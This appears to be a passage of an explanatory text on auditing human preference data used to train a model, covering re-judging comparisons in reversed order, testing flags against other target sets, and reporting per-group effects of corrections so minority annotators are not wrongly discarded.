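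Next, the developer should have the same people judge a sample of the comparisons again after a few weeks, with the two responses in the opposite order. The sample should include unflagged comparisons too. The results can be misleading, however. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, and everyone picks the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time. The first round then has about 23 choices of B, 19 of them sincere and four of them slips by supporters of A. On the second round, people repeat 79% of the choices of B but 94% of the choices of A. B's supporters look less reliable, although they are as careful as everyone else. The developer should therefore compare people's consistency across all their work, and correct a choice only if the person who made it reverses it.

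The developer should also repeat the search with a different target set, ideally one chosen by other people. In our example, the target set alone determines whether the search flags the twenty or the eighty. A comparison whose preferred answer refers to a missing link should look harmful under almost any sensible target set. If a comparison looks harmful only under the developer's own target set, the developer has found an annotator who disagrees with it.

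Finally, the developer should make the change on a copy of the model and compare the answers for each group, including users who share the flagged preference. An overall score isn't enough, because a standard measure of the distance between the old and new answers gives 0.2 whether B falls from 20% of answers to none or rises from 20% to 40%. The developer should separately report any view that has disappeared, and give the number of people behind each group's result. It should also decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept for any group.
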